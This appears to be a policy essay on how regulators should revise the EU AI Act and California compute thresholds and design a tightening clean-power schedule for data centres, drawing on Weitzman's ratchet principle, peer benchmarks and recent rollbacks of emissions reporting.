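The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by delegated act so that it keeps reflecting the state of the art. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the largest models.

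Suppose this year's models include 80 above 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 30 above 10²⁵ and 16 above 2 × 10²⁵. Next year every developer releases a replacement trained with five times as much compute. The number of new models that the rule covers depends on what the Commission does:

| Threshold next year | New models covered |
|---|---|
| Stays at 10²⁵ | 80 |
| Rises to 5 × 10²⁵ | 30 |
| Rises to 10²⁶ | 16 |

In the middle row, the number of models stays the same, but the invented model, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would drop out even though its capabilities wouldn't have changed. Fifty of next year's new models would also be excluded, including some more capable than models covered this year. The Commission could still designate individual models below the threshold, but it would have to learn about them first.

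One solution is to separate the duty to report from the duties that follow. The Commission could raise the threshold for risk assessments to 5 × 10²⁵ and still require a short compute report from every developer above 10²⁵. The report would take developers very little extra work, since they already have to estimate their compute to know whether they exceed a threshold. Without these reports, the regulator would have no figures for the models it had exempted from risk assessments, and it would struggle to tell whether exempting them had been a mistake.

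The AI Act sets no date for revising the threshold, but it does set dates for broader evaluations. The Commission must report on the act as a whole by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. A narrower report on energy is due a year earlier. In it, the Commission must review progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models and assess whether further measures are needed, "including binding measures". This is the closest the act comes to a process for moving from energy reporting to an energy target, though four years between reports is long given how quickly AI changes.

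From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the definitions that determine who the law covers, including the 10²⁶ threshold, still fit the technology, and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both tests are sensible, but the department will have to apply them without compute figures from developers.

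| Rule | Date | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU label | Review by end of 2028 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Classes stay the same |
| EU minimum standards | Proposal planned for second quarter of 2027 | Parliament and the member states' governments | No standards |
| German PUE limits | July 2027 and July 2030 | The dates are in the act | Limits tighten |
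| AI Act threshold | None | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Stays at 10²⁵ and covers more models |
| SB 53 threshold | Yearly from January 2027 | Legislature, after the department's advice | Stays at 10²⁶ and covers more models |

If no one acts, Germany's rules become stricter and coverage widens under both compute thresholds. The EU's data centre rules stay as they are, so opponents of tighter limits only have to cause delay.

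### How a ratchet punishes improvement

A regulator who reviews targets often and bases them on the latest results may get less improvement than one who rarely reviews them. Martin Weitzman explained why in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), a paper on planned economies, where a factory that beat its quota one year got a higher one the next.

Suppose a company earns a reward *b* for each unit by which it beats its target, and the regulator adds a share *k* of any overperformance to the next target. The company improves by one extra unit this year, then returns to its usual level.

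1. This year it earns an extra *b*.
2. Next year its target is stricter by *k*, so it loses *kb*.
3. It now falls short of the stricter target, and the regulator relaxes the target by the same share of the shortfall. The year after next, *k*(1 − *k*) of the increase remains, then *k*(1 − *k*)², and so on.

Money lost later matters less to the company. With a discount rate *r*, the losses are worth

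*b* × [*k*/(1 + *r*) + *k*(1 − *k*)/(1 + *r*)² + *k*(1 − *k*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …] = *bk*/(*k* + *r*)

Subtracting them from the original reward leaves

*b* − *bk*/(*k* + *r*) = *b*/(1 + *k*/*r*)

If *k* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1, the company keeps one sixth of the reward. For a data centre operator that earns $600,000 for each GWh it saves beyond its target, one extra GWh this year is worth only $100,000, so the operator would turn down a measure that costs $200,000 and saves one GWh. The fraction is the same for a permanent improvement. Saving one GWh every year from now on would be worth $6.6 million under a fixed target and $1.1 million under the tightening one.

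Weitzman's rule lets a target relax after a bad year. A strict ratchet doesn't, which makes it much worse for temporary improvements. If an unusually cool summer saves the operator one GWh, the ratchet makes the target 0.5 GWh stricter permanently. The stricter target costs the operator $300,000 a year, or $3 million in present value, and the reward for the saving is only $600,000, so the operator would do better to leave the chillers running.

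The operator keeps the electricity it saves, which at ten cents per kWh is worth $100,000 per GWh whatever the regulator does. So the ratchet effect matters most for improvements that don't pay for themselves, which are the ones a regulator is needed for. Some experimental evidence supports the theory. In the laboratory experiment in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), participants held back when nobody had competitors, but competition almost eliminated the effect. The market for leading AI models is very competitive, which may limit how much a developer would slow its own technical progress to get an easier target, but there is less competitive pressure to improve a building's cooling system.

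### Announced schedules and peer benchmarks

The simplest remedy is to announce the schedule in advance, as Germany did. A company's results then have no effect on its targets, so *k* is zero and the company keeps the whole reward. But the regulator has to choose the targets before it knows much, and it can set a cap that is far too generous, as happened in the EU ETS. The schedule also has to be credible, because operators who expect the regulator to rewrite it as soon as somebody does well will behave as if *k* were above zero.

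Less frequent reviews also help. If the regulator in the example adjusts the target every three years instead of every year, a permanent saving made just after a review is worth $2.6 million, or 40% of its value under a fixed target. But longer gaps between reviews can encourage operators to delay savings. If the regulator looks only at the final year before each review, an operator with a saving ready in that year gets about $1.8 million by acting at once and $2.4 million by waiting a year. Using the average of all three years would reduce the gain from waiting.

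The other remedy is to base each company's target on its competitors' results. The EU ETS does something like this when it gives factories free allowances using a benchmark set by the most efficient tenth of plants making the same product. A cement maker that improves its kiln barely shifts the benchmark, so it keeps nearly all the benefit.

Peer benchmarks work less well when a few companies own most of the sites. In Weitzman's example, the company loses five sixths of its reward when the target follows its own results. If the target follows the average of 20 equal sites with 20 different owners, each site moves the average by only a twentieth as much, and its owner loses about 4% of the reward. If one cloud company owns ten of the 20, it loses 42%. The regulator can avoid this by leaving a company's own sites out of the average that sets its targets. It also has to compare similar sites,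 which means grouping them at least by climate, as the industry's complaint about the EU label suggests.

### When reporting rules go backwards

A tightening schedule has no effect if the next government abolishes the reports. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected yearly emissions figures since 2010 and covers about 8,000 power stations, factories, fuel suppliers and other sites. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories and to suspend most reporting in the remaining category, oil and gas, until 2034. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act didn't oblige it to collect most of the data, and estimated that companies would save up to $2.4 billion.

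The argument about legal duty is the one relevant to AI. In a 2008 spending law, Congress told the agency to set up mandatory reporting but left nearly all the details to the agency, which can use its rule-making power to remove requirements as well as add them. The federal compute reports planned in 2024 had an even weaker legal basis, an executive order that the next president revoked on his first day.

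Ending a reporting programme does more lasting harm than suspending a target, because a government can restore a target within a year or two but can't go back and measure emissions that went unrecorded. Without a baseline, every later claim of progress is harder to test.

Lawmakers can also roll back a reporting rule by raising its threshold. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit the bloc's sustainability reporting directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The original rules had covered roughly 50,000 companies, including large companies with as few as 250 employees, and most of them no longer have to report. The directive remains, but anyone tracking a typical medium-sized company's emissions will have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

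### A six-year schedule

The schedule below is for a country that has no carbon price and wants to reduce emissions from the data centres that run AI. It applies to every data centre with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, whatever work it does, because a meter can't separate AI from other work. The target is for the share of a site's electricity that comes from clean sources on the same grid, in the same hour the site uses it. Gas burned on site counts against that share. AI developers file the model form described earlier but have no target, since nobody can yet compare energy per task fairly between models.

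The invented cluster's site uses 235 GWh a year on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh. Contracts with solar farms cover half of the site's consumption hour by hour, and for simplicity we assume the other half causes emissions at the grid's average rate.

| Year | Step | Clean share required | Emissions if the site just complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulator approves monitoring plans; operators record hourly use | None | 47,000 tonnes |
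| 2 | Second year of data; verifiers check the first year's filings | None | 47,000 tonnes |
| 3 | Data-quality gate by 30 June; baseline published by 30 September | None | 47,000 tonnes |
| 4 | First target | 60% | 37,600 tonnes |
| 5 | Second target; review begins | 65% | 32,900 tonnes |
| 6 | Third target; review decides by 30 June | 70% | 28,200 tonnes |

#### Baseline

The baseline is the average of the first two years, so one unusual summer affects it less. The law fixes the targets for years four to six before anyone files a report, so an operator can't get an easier target by making its baseline look bad. The regulator uses the baseline only to track total emissions and to judge later whether the targets were too easy.

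#### Data-quality gate

The data pass if operators' filings cover at least 90% of the electricity that utilities sold to data centres on the list, and at least 90% of the sites that verifiers checked have errors below 5%. Verifiers check every site above 10 MW and a random fifth of the rest. The first EU reporting round would very likely have failed, because so many sites didn't file.

A gate like this could reward bad reporting if failure postponed the targets indefinitely, so the law allows only one delay, of one year. From the first target onwards, the regulator treats any site that doesn't file as having no clean power. At a charge of $40 for each megawatt-hour below the target, the invented site would pay $940,000 in the first target year if it honestly reported that it was still at 50% clean power, and $5.6 million if it filed nothing.

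On this grid, $40 per megawatt-hour equals $100 per tonne of CO₂. An operator might still prefer to pay if clean power at night cost more than that. The law therefore adds any shortfall to the next year's requirement, much as the ETS requires companies to surrender missing allowances even after they pay the fine.

#### Review trigger

The regular review begins in year five, when the first verified results under a target are available. The regulator has to decide on new targets by the middle of year six, and they take effect in year eight, which gives operators eighteen months to sign contracts. If the regulator doesn't decide, the required share keeps rising by five points a year until it reaches 90%, so nobody gets a weaker target by delaying the decision.

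The review comes early if sites using half of the sector's electricity already meet the 70% target in year four, which would suggest that the target was too easy. No owner counts for more than a tenth of the total in this test, so a single large company can't prevent a review by keeping its sites below the target. The review also comes early if the sector's total emissions rise more than 20% above the baseline, which can happen even as the clean share improves. If the sector went from 50% to 60% clean power on the same grid, total emissions would pass that limit once electricity use had grown by half. EU data centres used 68 TWh in 2024, and Mereu cites a projection of 114 TWh by 2030, which implies that their use would grow by half in just under five years.

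An early review can change the targets from year seven onwards but not the three already announced. If it could change those three, operators would have the same reason to hold back as Weitzman's factories, because better performance could lead to tighter targets.

#### Safeguard against weakening

The regulator may lower a target by up to five points for one year, but only after an independent body has published a finding that the grid can't supply enough clean power. The original schedule resumes after that year. For the invented site, using this exception in year four would permit another 4,700 tonnes. The regulator may change a counting method only if it recalculates the baseline with the new method. It may raise the 1 MW threshold only if the remaining sites still account for 90% of the sector's electricity.

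The act itself should contain the duty to report, in a separate part from the targets, so that a government that suspends the targets still receives the data. A later legislature could repeal both parts, so to limit the damage, the act should also require utilities to keep each site's hourly meter readings for at least ten years. Utilities need much of this data for billing anyway, and a future regulator could use it to reconstruct most of a missing baseline, though not the part covering power generated on site.
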